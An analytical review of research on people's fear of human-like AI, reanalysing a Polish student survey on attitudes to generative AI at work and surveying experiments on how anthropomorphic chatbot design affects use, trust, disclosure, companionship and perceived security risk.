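The survey draws on two models of why people take up new technology. In the Technology Acceptance Model (1989), people's judgements of how useful a technology would be and how easy it would be to use shape their attitude towards it. That attitude shapes their intention to use it, which leads to use. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (2003) uses the terms "performance expectancy" for usefulness and "effort expectancy" for ease of use. It adds social influence, meaning what people think others expect of them, and facilitating conditions, such as training and technical support.

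If an office worker expects a new accounting program to save her an hour a day, finds it simple, sees her manager using it and has a colleague who can help, both models predict that she will use it. The models are less useful if she knows the program would save her an hour but dislikes it because it talks about its feelings. Sikorski and colleagues add that the models' standard questions don't directly address the fear of losing one's job or one's special position as a human.

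Some researchers have added such concerns to the models. University of Florida's *A new study highlights policies and strategies for leveraging social networks* (2025) describes a longitudinal study that treated AI ethics as a link between social influence and acceptance. Sikorski's team instead proposed that fear of interacting with AI, fear of AI with human traits, and belief in human uniqueness worsen people's attitude to AI and so reduce their use of it.

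### The AGAWA survey

The team collected answers online between February and mid-March 2025. After excluding people who weren't students or were much older than the rest, they had 296 participants from 24 Polish institutions, with an average age of 21. Most studied social sciences, and 114 studied psychology or cognitive science.

The researchers measured the three obstacles with Polish questionnaires about robots, replacing "robot" with "artificial intelligence". They dropped the statement about being nervous just standing in front of a robot, which makes no sense for a chatbot. Most statements about human traits still concern imagined machines that are alive or have real emotions.

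To measure attitudes, the team tested eight statements, some adapted from its earlier study of the video-game industry, and kept the four that each person tended to answer similarly. These four make up the AGAWA scale, short for attitudes to generative AI as a work associate. Students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average.

| Statement, paraphrased | Loading |
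|---|---|
| Companies that use generative AI will soon have an advantage over companies that don't | 0.770 |
| Companies should use generative AI as much as they legally can | 0.796 |
| Generative AI will support me in my work | 0.776 |
| I have no moral objection to using generative AI to help with work | 0.769 |

The average score was 4.30, which is slightly favourable. But the scale is narrower than its name suggests. None of its four statements mentions a colleague, a voice, a personality or feelings, so a student could agree with all of them while thinking of a program that tidies up spreadsheets.

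The scale also leaves out job fears, although the researchers' definition of a negative attitude includes them. They tested statements about AI threatening one's job and replacing knowledge workers, but the answers didn't group with those to the other four statements. A translator who expects to lose her job to AI could therefore get a high score, because she may be quite sure that companies using AI will have an advantage.

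Only the last statement is about morality, and it doesn't cover the reasons for objecting. A student might think it wrong to give human work to a machine, or might be angry that companies trained AI on artists' work without permission. The paper reports only the average of the four answers, so readers can't tell whether fear of human-like AI was correlated with moral objection or only with doubts about usefulness.

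Sikorski and colleagues suggest that employers could use the scale in recruitment. Applicants would easily guess which answers the employer wanted, so their scores would be a poor predictor of their willingness to work with AI.

### What the fears predicted

Students who were more afraid had less favourable attitudes to AI at work. The table gives the correlations, all of which are statistically significant.

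| | Attitude to AI at work | Fear of interaction | Fear of human traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of interaction | −0.562 | | |
| Fear of human traits | −0.435 | 0.661 | |
| Belief in human uniqueness | −0.225 | 0.495 | 0.500 |

Fear of interaction shares about 32% of its variation with attitude, fear of human traits 19%, and belief in human uniqueness only 5%.

The researchers also asked students how often they used generative AI, with five options from "never" to "almost every day or every day". Students with a better attitude toward AI used it more, with a correlation of 0.568. The paper's table gives this correlation a minus sign, which would mean that students with a better attitude used AI less. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the text gives a positive number and treats it as confirming the team's hypothesis.

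The paper doesn't report how closely either of the two fears or belief in human uniqueness was related to how often students used AI. If the team's model is right and fear affects use only through attitude, the correlation between fear of human traits and use should be roughly −0.435 × 0.568, or about −0.25. Fear of human traits would then account for about 6% of the variation in use.

Other surveys also suggest that fear predicts what people think of AI better than whether they use it. In *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, a study of nursing students, AI anxiety had a correlation of 0.658 with negative attitudes but only −0.190 with use. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper reports an average job-anxiety score of 25.7 on a scale with a stated maximum of 25. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025)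 found that computing students who used AI more for programming tended to be less worried about it, but the relationship was weak. These studies measured worry about AI in general, and students who are worried about AI may still use it to finish their coursework.

### How much the fear of human traits adds

Students who feared human traits also tended to be nervous about interacting with AI at all, and that nervousness went with a worse attitude. The correlation of −0.435 therefore doesn't show that human traits themselves put students off. The question is whether, among students equally nervous about interaction, those who fear human traits more still have a worse attitude.

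A partial correlation answers this. Sikorski and colleagues didn't calculate one, but their published figures are enough to do so. Three correlations are needed:

- *a* = −0.435, between fear of human traits and attitude
- *b* = 0.661, between the two fears
- *c* = −0.562, between fear of interaction and attitude

The partial correlation between fear of human traits and attitude, with fear of interaction held constant, is

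(*a* − *b* × *c*) / √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

The product *b* × *c* is −0.371, which is the correlation that fear of human traits would have with attitude if the two were related only because of its overlap with fear of interaction. Subtracting it from −0.435 leaves −0.064. Dividing that by the denominator, √(0.563 × 0.684) = 0.621, gives about −0.10.

So most of the original correlation disappears. The remaining correlation has a p-value of about 0.08, so it could be due to chance. The same formula gives the other values in this table.

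| Predictor of attitude | Nothing held constant | Fear of interaction held constant | Fear of human traits held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of interaction | −0.56 | | −0.41 |
| Fear of human traits | −0.44 | −0.10 | |
| Belief in human uniqueness | −0.23 | +0.07 | −0.01 |

Fear of interaction keeps most of its predictive strength, while belief in human uniqueness has almost no relationship with attitude once either fear is held constant. Fear of human traits explains less than one additional percentage point of the variation in students' attitudes after accounting for how nervous they are about interacting with AI.

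The lower reliability of the questionnaire on human traits doesn't explain why it was the weaker predictor. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently people answer the statements in a scale. It was 0.73 for fear of human traits and 0.83 for fear of interaction, and a less reliable measure tends to predict less well in a comparison like this one. But correcting all the correlations for unreliability moves the partial correlation for fear of human traits from −0.10 to roughly zero.

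The correction also shows that the two fears are hard to tell apart in this sample. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.661 by √(0.73 × 0.83) gives about 0.85, an estimate of how strongly the two fears would correlate if both were measured without error. With that much overlap, a few ambiguous statements could determine which fear seems to matter. One candidate is the statement about feeling relaxed while talking, which belonged about equally to both subscales in the original Polish study of robots.

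The partial correlation may also understate the effect of fearing human traits. A student may dread opening a chatbot because it might tell him that it is sad. In that case, his fear of human traits causes his fear of interaction, and holding fear of interaction constant removes part of the effect of fearing human traits. The original −0.435 would then be the better figure. The survey doesn't show how many students feared interaction for this reason and how many were simply unsure what to type.

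### From human uniqueness to refusal

Sikorski and colleagues explain their results with an argument about boundaries:

1. People who believe firmly in human uniqueness think that the line between humans and AI should not be crossed.
2. When AI shows creativity, empathy or independent reasoning, they feel that it is crossing the line, and they react with "unease or moral resistance".
3. This reaction gives them a worse attitude to working with AI, so they use it less.
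4. Easing people's worries about interaction and human-like features should therefore increase adoption.

The survey gives little support to the claim that people want to defend a boundary between humans and machines. The questionnaire on human uniqueness measures what people predict about AI, not whether they would mind if those predictions turned out wrong. Better evidence comes from experiments in which lifelike or disobedient robots made people feel that human identity was under threat, but those experiments didn't involve generative AI or work.

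The students also only filled in a questionnaire, so they did not react to an AI that crossed the line between human and machine. Belief in human uniqueness did correlate with both fears, at about 0.50 each, as one would expect if the belief causes unease. The near-zero partial correlations also fit this idea, because if the belief affects attitude only by making people uneasy, it should stop predicting attitude once unease is held constant.

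The same numbers would appear if the belief had no effect and a general dislike of AI affected students' answers to every questionnaire. The researchers describe the fears and beliefs as a coherent set that reinforce each other, which is different from a chain that starts with belief in human uniqueness.

Moral resistance is the least tested part of the argument, because only one of the four statements in the attitude scale measures it. The recommendation to ease people's worries may help a student who is nervous about chatbots, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who thinks using them is wrong. Most American opponents of particular uses of AI said that no change in the consequences would alter their view.

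The survey is also limited as evidence of how attitudes affect adoption at work, because it asked students how often they used AI tools at the time, and many were using them to study. Their future employers may require them to use AI, or may offer an AI agent that does much more than the chatbots they knew in early 2025. Sikorski and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is limited to Polish students and want to repeat the survey with knowledge workers and in other countries.

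### Which comes first

In the team's model, fear worsens people's attitude toward AI, which reduces their use of it. Yet they recommend introducing future employees to AI through games and team exercises, even starting in preschool, so that people become comfortable with it. This advice assumes that use reduces fear. Both effects could be real, but a survey taken at one time can't show how much each contributes.

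Researchers have modeled the relationship in both directions. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees* treats AI anxiety as a cause that lowers people's intention to use AI through perceived risk and attitudes (an indirect effect of −0.20). *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, which surveyed 1,482 students, instead models attitudes as a cause of anxiety (−0.234). That model fitted the data acceptably, but this doesn't establish the direction of the effect, because the same correlations are often just as consistent with the reverse.

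A third factor could also produce both fear and avoidance. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People who consistently had more political trust, especially trust in the EU, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. Distrust of institutions may make people both wary of AI and unwilling to use it, in which case making chatbots less eerie would change little.

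Repeated surveys of the same people can help sort this out. A cross-lagged panel model uses them to test whether fear predicts later changes in use, and whether use predicts later changes in fear. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues, in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, applied this method to three surveys of American employees and found support for a model of how trust in AI develops. Trust isn't simply the absence of fear, but the same method would suit the Polish question well.

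### Whether using AI reduces the fear

Researchers have also measured people's anxiety before and after giving them experience with AI. In two Turkish classrooms, the experience made no detectable difference.

Alan, Büyük and Çavuş Alan (2026), in *From Tradition to Future in Veterinary Public Health Education*, expected a ChatGPT lesson to make 60 veterinary students less anxious about AI. A researcher typed four questions about food poisoning into ChatGPT while the class watched the answers on a screen. The average score on a short version of the AI Anxiety Scale, which runs from 16 to 80, went from 43.7 to 42.3, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.517). The lesson was a very limited exposure to AI, since the students didn't use the program themselves and all but two had used AI before.

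*The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* (Sat, 2025) reports a better test, using a longer course. Thirty-four trainee teachers used AI tools for most of a 14-week course on planning a research project, from finding a question to writing up the results. Neither their AI anxiety nor their score on the "AI configuration" subscale, which measures fear of humanoid AI, changed reliably.

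The study had no comparison group, and with only 34 people it could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more. The configuration result still helps show what kind of experience might matter. Using a chatbot to summarise articles gives people little reason to change their minds about humanoid machines. Someone who fears a chatbot's claims to have feelings would need to hear such claims and find that nothing bad came of them.

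Conversations about personal matters come closer to that. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants rated the model slightly more competent and useful each day, and felt closer to it. By the end, they also found it more acceptable for people to seek care (up 0.45 points on the researchers' scale) or friendship (up 0.47) from a chatbot, and to share intimate information with one (up 0.74).

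These changes matter because many moral objections focus on AI in human roles. A few days of pleasant advice apparently made such roles seem more acceptable. But every participant talked to a model, so the results don't show how much people's answers would have changed simply because they answered the same questions twice. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end, and people who disliked the conversations may have been more likely to leave. Participants also rated how creepy the chatbot was, but the study compared these ratings between its three versions, not between the first and last days, so the results don't show whether creepiness faded.

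Other trials also show that use can change preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The conversations shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen AI for emotional support. Since the researchers assigned the use, it must have come before the change in preferences.

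Liking doesn't always grow with exposure, though. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and sociable. People found the cold versions more engaging over time, by 0.19 points a day on a 100-point scale, and the warm ones less engaging, by 0.17 points a day. Repeated contact seems to have reduced both their initial coolness towards the formal versions and their initial excitement about the sociable ones.

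Something similar may happen over longer periods. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their negative attitudes to AI fell from 3.45 to 3.17 and their positive attitudes from 3.84 to 3.65, while their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87. They seem to have come to rely on AI more while feeling less strongly about it either way, so the fall in negative attitudes may not simply be fear wearing off. In the acceptance models, by contrast, use grows because attitudes improve.

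A larger American study surveyed more than 1,000 people six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to tell it personal information, according to WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast's summary of the research. The decline was sharpest for personally meaningful activities, while professional writing held fairly steady. People may have learned where AI was useful and stopped trying it elsewhere.

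The same summary reports that people who attributed more human qualities to AI were more willing to delegate to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-likeness mainly puts people off, although people who already like a system may also see it as more human. The finding is compatible with Sikorski's results, because seeing human qualities in a familiar chatbot is different from fearing a future AI with real emotions.

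### Workers who use AI and worry about it

People who use AI often can be more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Gallup surveyed employed Americans four times between 2023 and early 2026. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their job to it within five years. The gap reached 6.7 percentage points in 2024.

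A translator who uses AI every day sees how much of her work it can do, while a colleague who never uses it can go on assuming that it is overrated. Occupation explains part of the link between AI use and fear, because people whose tasks AI can do are more afraid of losing them and probably have more use for AI too. But Makridis also compared the same workers over time, which rules out stable differences in personality or type of job. A change such as a company's reorganisation could still have increased both a worker's use of AI and her fear.

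The link between frequent AI use and fear was weaker among workers who felt well managed. It was 6.8 percentage points smaller among those who felt strongly respected than among other workers, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Among infrequent users, the quality of management made little difference to how fearful they were. The fear evidently depends on what people expect their employer to do with AI as well as on AI itself.

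*People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which young people used AI more than any other age group but were also the most likely to expect it to harm society. This shows that a worried person may go on using AI, as many young Americans seem to do. The survey measured general concern about AI, so it doesn't show how experience affects unease about human-like systems.

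The fear can do harm even when it doesn't reduce AI use. When workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job, they were less engaged, more burnt out, and 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job than when the same people had no such worry. An employer who tracked only how often staff used chatbots would miss this, because the most frequent users were also the most likely to be afraid.

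## What happens to use when AI is made more human-like

Many workers who fear losing their jobs to AI use it several times a week, so people's worries are a poor guide to what they will do. Experiments that vary how human-like a machine is and record how people respond are a better guide. On average, people in these experiments prefer the more human-like version, although the preference is modest and disappears in some settings. This suggests that unease about human-likeness is not the main influence on use.

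### The average effect

*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined 108 samples, totaling 11,053 people, from research on service robots, chatbots and other AI. People were more willing to use machines they found more human-like. The correlation was 0.35 after correction for measurement error, which corresponds to about 12% of the variation in willingness. Perceived human-likeness was also correlated with most other favorable opinions of the machine.

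| Opinion of the machine | Correlation with perceived human-likeness |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 0.54 |
| Likable | 0.53 |
| Satisfying | 0.41 |
| Would use it | 0.35 |
| Useful | 0.32 |
| Safe | 0.31 |
| Easy to use | 0.25 |
| Trustworthy | 0.19 |
| Causes negative feelings | No reliable correlation |

These numbers concern anthropomorphism because Blut and colleagues used ratings of how human-like a machine seemed, whatever its makers had intended. A customer may call a chatbot human-like because she is pleased that it gave her a refund. A company that gave its chatbot a face because of the 0.35 figure might therefore gain much less than it expected.

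People with more negative attitudes towards robots saw them as slightly more human-like (0.17), as did people who were anxious about computers (0.20). One possible explanation, from Epley's theory, is that anxious people have a stronger motive to make sense of a machine. Seeing a machine as human-like can therefore accompany wariness as well as liking, although overall it is linked to greater willingness to use the machine.

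Blut and colleagues also tested whether that link is curved, as the uncanny valley would suggest, and found that it was linear. This is weak evidence against a drop if their data, like those of Mara and colleagues, included few machines that people found almost human. They tested whether a robot's size, cuteness or physical body changed the strength of the link, but single out its gender and the type of service. The strength differed for services that look after people's possessions, such as laundry, and those that engage their minds, such as teaching or entertainment.

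According to TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021), Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that giving robots human-like features improved how people perceived them, felt about them and behaved towards them. But they found no evidence that such features made robots seem safer or helped people and robots do a task together. In Blut's data, people who saw a robot as more human-like did think it safer. One explanation for the difference is that people who like a robot rate it well on everything, including human-likeness and safety, and designers can't produce that effect just by adding human-like features.

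Human-like design had the clearest benefits for social robots, in settings such as care. In industry, a human-like appearance can lower trust in a robot by obscuring the fact that it is a tool. Human-like features worked best when they helped with the task, such as eyes that move to show what the robot is working on.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2023) pooled 82 samples on chatbots alone. Human-likeness had a positive effect on customers' attitudes and behaviour, but no clear effect on their negative attitudes. If fear of human-like AI were widespread and strong, one would expect human-likeness to make the average customer more hostile, but apparently it didn't. Nor did it reassure people who were already hostile.

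*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) compared robots, chatbots and algorithms with human staff, using 327 studies with 281,954 respondents. Customers tended to be sceptical of the machines, but chose them and bought from them much as they did with people. Customers' feeling that they were dealing with something human-like clearly benefited only one of the three types of machine, and could be irrelevant or harmful for the others. Feeling that they were dealing with a machine could benefit all three, since people value qualities such as speed and reliability. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that machines needn't be human-like to replace human staff in these roles.

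### One chatbot in six countries

Most of the pooled studies predate chatbots that can talk about almost anything. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted in real time with versions of GPT-4o. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The plainest version had a robot emoji and a steady, factual manner. The table shows how many points more human-like people rated the other three, on a 5-point scale.

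| Version | What the researchers changed | Increase in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like design | A name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, uneven reply speed and length | 0.20 |
| Sociable conversation | Empathy, warmth, follow-up questions, adapting to the user's style | 0.18 |
| Both | All of the above | 0.39 |

People wrote more to the most human-like version of the chatbot than to the plainest (*d* = 0.25), so the average person talking to the most human-like version was more active than about 60% of those talking to the plainest. The paper describes this measure as the number of messages in one place and as their length in another. The extra activity may also overstate people's interest, because polite people will answer a chatbot's follow-up questions and the human-like versions wrote more themselves.

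Overall, making the chatbot more human-like did not change how much people trusted it. In a game with real incentives, people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they entrusted almost identical amounts to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. People also did not think the human-like versions were more competent or intelligent, which may be why they did not trust them more.

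The averages hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use AI again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a name and informal language but little warmth had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with human-like machines, may have found this version insincere.

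These national results are tentative. Only about 100 people in each country tried each version, and comparing three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries makes 108 comparisons, of which about five would look significant by chance alone. The three Japanese results all point the same way, but they aren't independent, because someone who doesn't see a chatbot as a friend is also less likely to want to use it again. Japanese participants also didn't reliably rate any version as more human-like than the plain one, so they may have reacted to the emoji and slang without thinking that the chatbot seemed more like a person.

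### Preference for plainer text

People who choose between two written answers often pick the less human-sounding one. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds with a simple calculation:

1. Take the first 300 characters of the text.
2. Use GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable the text is with "He said" or "She said" in front of it, and how probable it is with "It said".
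3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

"Hello!" scores above zero, because people say hello more often than things do. Computer code scores below zero.

The researchers applied this measure to more than 400,000 examples from collections in which people had compared answers to the same prompt. In every collection, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. The largest gap was 4%, in a collection with many questions about contested values. (The paper's worked example gives the preferred answers the higher score, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's conclusion.) For greetings, however, people preferred "Hi! How can I help you?" to something more abrupt. The preference for less human-sounding answers didn't vary reliably with age, gender, race or familiarity with language models.

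Part of this preference may be for better models, since in many of the pairs the two answers came from different models. When a user asked how old it was, one model said it was 30, while another explained that it was an AI. A person who rejects the first answer may be objecting to the false statement rather than the tone.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a fairer test with a single model. They trained a version of Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-sounding answer, then asked people to compare it with the original. People preferred the plainer version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even this small lead may not come from tone, because training on answers that people like can improve a model in other ways. The test suggests that people like a chatbot about as much when its tone is plainer, but not that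 they dislike a human-like tone.

Some participants called the original "friendly" and "engaging", and others called it "too friendly". People who chose the plainer answers said those answers gave more information in fewer words. A few objected to false emotion, including one who disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". That complaint is closer to the deception argument than to eeriness.

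This preference for plainer text seems to contradict what people say they want. In a first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted briefly with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, and 76.2% said they would like future AI to be more human-like than the one they had just used. But the researchers had instructed that chatbot not to claim human characteristics, so people were comparing future AI with a fairly restrained one. The same person might also want a lively partner for a chat about cooking and a terse one for help with code.

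Users may mean something different by "more human-like" than researchers do. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% how quickly it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. Many of those who asked for a more human-like AI may just have wanted one that was easier to talk to.

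### Anger, embarrassment and the AI label

Making a chatbot more human-like can backfire when it raises expectations the chatbot can't meet. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* (Zhang and Abdullah, 2026) cites research in which human-likeness lowered satisfaction and purchase intentions among angry customers. Suppose an airline cancels a man's flight and its chatbot, Emma, says it understands how stressful this must be. He may expect it to do what a sympathetic employee would do, such as find him another seat. If it can only offer a link to a form, he may well end up angrier than if the airline had just shown him the form.

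In three experiments with 832 people in total, Zhang and Abdullah found that a human-like chatbot made people feel closer to it and trust it more emotionally, and that they then relied on its recommendations with less thought. But when a very human-like chatbot behaved inconsistently, for example by failing to understand something, people became less certain about it and examined its advice more carefully. People mainly concerned with avoiding losses reacted more strongly to the inconsistency, while those looking for gains responded more to the closeness.

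Across the experiments, results were best at a moderate degree of human-likeness and worsened beyond that. This inverted U conflicts with the linear relationship that Blut and colleagues found. Inconsistency may explain part of the difference, because people have more expectations of a chatbot that seems more human, and it can violate them. Careful scrutiny can still benefit customers, though, by stopping them from following bad advice.

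Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, reports that tasks with a social risk, such as losing face in front of others, largely worsened people's perceptions of machines compared with human staff. This is evidence against the idea that machines are ideal for embarrassing purchases because they can't think badly of anyone. For psychologically risky tasks, however, people thought machines were no less competent than humans. Miederer also rejects the assumption that customers prefer human staff just because machines aren't human-like enough.

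This research compares machines with people, so it doesn't show whether a more human-like machine would make an embarrassing purchase easier or harder. Someone buying a cream for a rash might prefer a plain order form to a chatbot with a woman's photograph, because a face suggests that someone is watching, or might prefer the chatbot because it could offer some sympathy.

Labelling the speaker as AI can also remove part of the benefit. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which 492 people did a text version of an exercise that helps strangers become close quickly. The replies they received had been written in advance by either a person or a language model. In emotional conversations, the model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only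 when the model's replies were labelled as human.

The model's replies were evidently good enough to bring people closer, so its disadvantage came from people knowing that an AI wrote them. An AI label had the same effect, though smaller, on how people rated sympathetic advice. This tempts companies to hide the label, which the European and Californian disclosure laws are partly meant to prevent.

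Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't remove every benefit of making it human-like. All the participants in the six-country experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and they still wrote more to the human-like version. For companies that are open about using AI, experiments in which everyone knows are a better guide than those that hide the machine's identity, which may exaggerate the benefits.

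### Glad that others have it

Mathur and colleagues found that people can support socially skilled machines in principle without wanting one themselves. Support exceeded willingness to use the machines by 0.14 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the scenario. Participants were most willing to seek out a chatbot that would alert them if an elderly parent fell (0.71). They were least willing to seek out a robot, operated remotely by a person, that would suggest a break when they were overwhelmed with work (0.43). Because 0.5 is neutral, participants were closer to indifferent than opposed even to this service.

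The gap was smaller among people who rated their knowledge of AI more highly. The table compares the quarters of participants with the lowest and highest self-rated AI literacy.

| Average rating, 0 to 1 | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Would seek it out | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Would avoid it | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Glad it exists for others | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The difference between seeking the service and being glad of it falls from 0.24 to 0.17. Literacy was also still linked to these ratings after the researchers accounted for how often people used chatbots and robots, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the link.

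Some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. For the statement about others, participants rated whether they would be glad that the service existed for people "who wanted to use it", which is easy to agree with because it commits them to nothing. Mathur and colleagues regard the avoidance rating as a more direct sign of rejection than low willingness to seek out a service. Even in the quarter of participants with the lowest literacy, the avoidance rating was slightly below neutral.

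The survey gives little evidence that fear of human-likeness explains the gap. Participants who thought current AI was more socially intelligent were more willing to seek out these services (a correlation of 0.40) and less inclined to avoid them (−0.35). Social intelligence isn't the same as human-likeness, but participants who saw more of one tended to see more of the other (0.56). The researchers also told everyone that the systems would store and process data about their interactions, which is a good reason to keep such a system out of one's home even if it has no human qualities.

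### Four uses compared

#### Routine service

The best evidence is on routine service, such as answering a customer's question or recommending a product, and it supports making machines moderately human-like. In Blut and colleagues' analysis, customers were drawn to machines that seemed more human, more because those machines also seemed useful or intelligent than because customers felt rapport with them. Giving a chatbot a name and a smile is therefore unlikely to make up for its failure to find a customer's order. Angry customers are better served by a plain manner and a quick way to reach someone who can fix the problem.

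#### Sensitive disclosure

Making an AI more human-like seems to make a conversation about private matters feel less remote, but not like a conversation with a person. In *Who is more trustworthy?*, Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026) showed people screenshots of medical triage, in which a patient describes a problem and learns where to go for treatment. The adviser was a human doctor, a more human-like AI or a less human-like AI.

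For everyday problems, people felt as close to the human-like AI as to the human doctor. For sensitive ones, they felt closest to the human doctor, then to the human-like AI, and furthest from the machine-like AI. They also trusted human doctors more overall, though the difference was smaller when AI adoption was high.

Participants in these four experiments only looked at other people's conversations, so the results don't show that warmth makes people disclose more. Some patients may also not want to feel close to an adviser. Someone who has hidden a drinking problem from his doctor for years might tell a machine about it because it feels remote. The evidence supports a warm manner for sensitive conversations, but not false claims of experience, which may backfire, as they apparently did for the faceless AI counsellor.

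#### Companionship

An AI companion can appeal to people without seeming human. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study at the Singapore University of Technology and Design in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked aloud to Ami Chat, a chatbot that replies in short, colloquial phrases and has a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman. Participants were more inclined to use it if its responses felt genuine and the conversation felt like one with a friend, but less inclined if they saw it as more human-like.

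Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, explains that "being socially engaging is not the same as being human-like". The distinction is useful, but the headline goes further than the evidence. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the researchers did not compare a companion that pretended to be human with one that didn't. Ratings of genuineness, friendliness and human-likeness also tend to overlap. If the researchers analysed them together, the negative result for human-likeness reflects only the part of that rating not shared with the other two, which may be the sense that the chatbot is putting on an act.

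The result also contrasts with the robot-face experiment by Tu and colleagues, in which people aged 60 or over liked faces more the more human they looked. Older people may enjoy a realistic face in a photograph but not want a cartoon woman to seem like a real friend.

The closeness that Kleinert and colleagues found in a first conversation may not last, since people's interest in the warmest chatbots declined during the four-week British trial. The evidence supports designing companions that listen and reply well and are open about being machines. It doesn't yet show how human-like a companion should be for someone who talks to it every day for years.

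#### Delegated work

None of these studies varied how human-like an AI agent was and measured whether people delegated more work to it. The closest evidence is Roesler and colleagues' finding that human-like features didn't help people and robots do tasks together. A robot's eyes can signal its current task. A software agent might do the equivalent by listing the steps it has completed and warning users before it does anything irreversible, neither of which requires a personality.

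Autonomy is probably a bigger obstacle to use than tone, since the autonomous version of the fictional assistant Corion was the one that made AI seem more harmful. A friendly name also doesn't limit the damage when an agent deletes the wrong files. The evidence so far gives some reason to make agents easier to monitor and stop, but little reason to make them more human-like.

### When comfort hides risk

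Making people less afraid through human-like design is good for them only if their fear was excessive. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and his team surveyed 277 users of AI voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), users who found an assistant more human-like enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less likely to plan to stop using it. Human-likeness was linked to lower perceived risk only through enjoyment. The relationship was also curved, with perceived risk falling faster as people grew more comfortable.

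According to Chen, people use their feelings as a shortcut when they can't inspect the technology. If an assistant has a friendly voice, he says, "you also tend to trust it and forget about the security risk". But a friendly voice can lower the user's sense of risk without changing where a company stores recordings or who can listen to them.

The survey can't establish that a human-like voice causes this, because the researchers didn't give people different voices. People who enjoy gadgets may both hear more humanity in them and worry less about security. All 277 participants already used voice assistants, so the sample leaves out people who avoided them because of the voice or the privacy policy. The researchers measured perceived risk, so their results don't show whether comfortable users underestimated the danger or anxious ones exaggerated it.

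The six-country experiment is somewhat reassuring. If human-likeness generally made people less cautious, participants should have entrusted more points to the human-like chatbot, and they didn't. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues therefore argue against blanket restrictions on human-like design. But the experiment covered only brief chats on everyday topics, and they acknowledge that medical, financial or emotional advice might be different. Three of the four researchers work at Google, which sells its own chatbot, though they have published the conversations for others to check.

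Making people less uneasy about a human-like voice does no harm in itself, but it is a problem if the voice's friendly manner also reduces a justified worry about security. Most questionnaires about fear of AI would record both changes as improvements, so designers need to know whether people judge the risk correctly as well as whether they feel comfortable.

Zhang and Abdullah call this kind of judgement calibration, meaning that people are confident when they are right and doubtful when they are likely to be wrong. They found that the better calibrated people were, the more their decisions gained from relying on the chatbot. So two customers who follow its advice equally often can get very different results, depending on whether they notice when the advice is bad.

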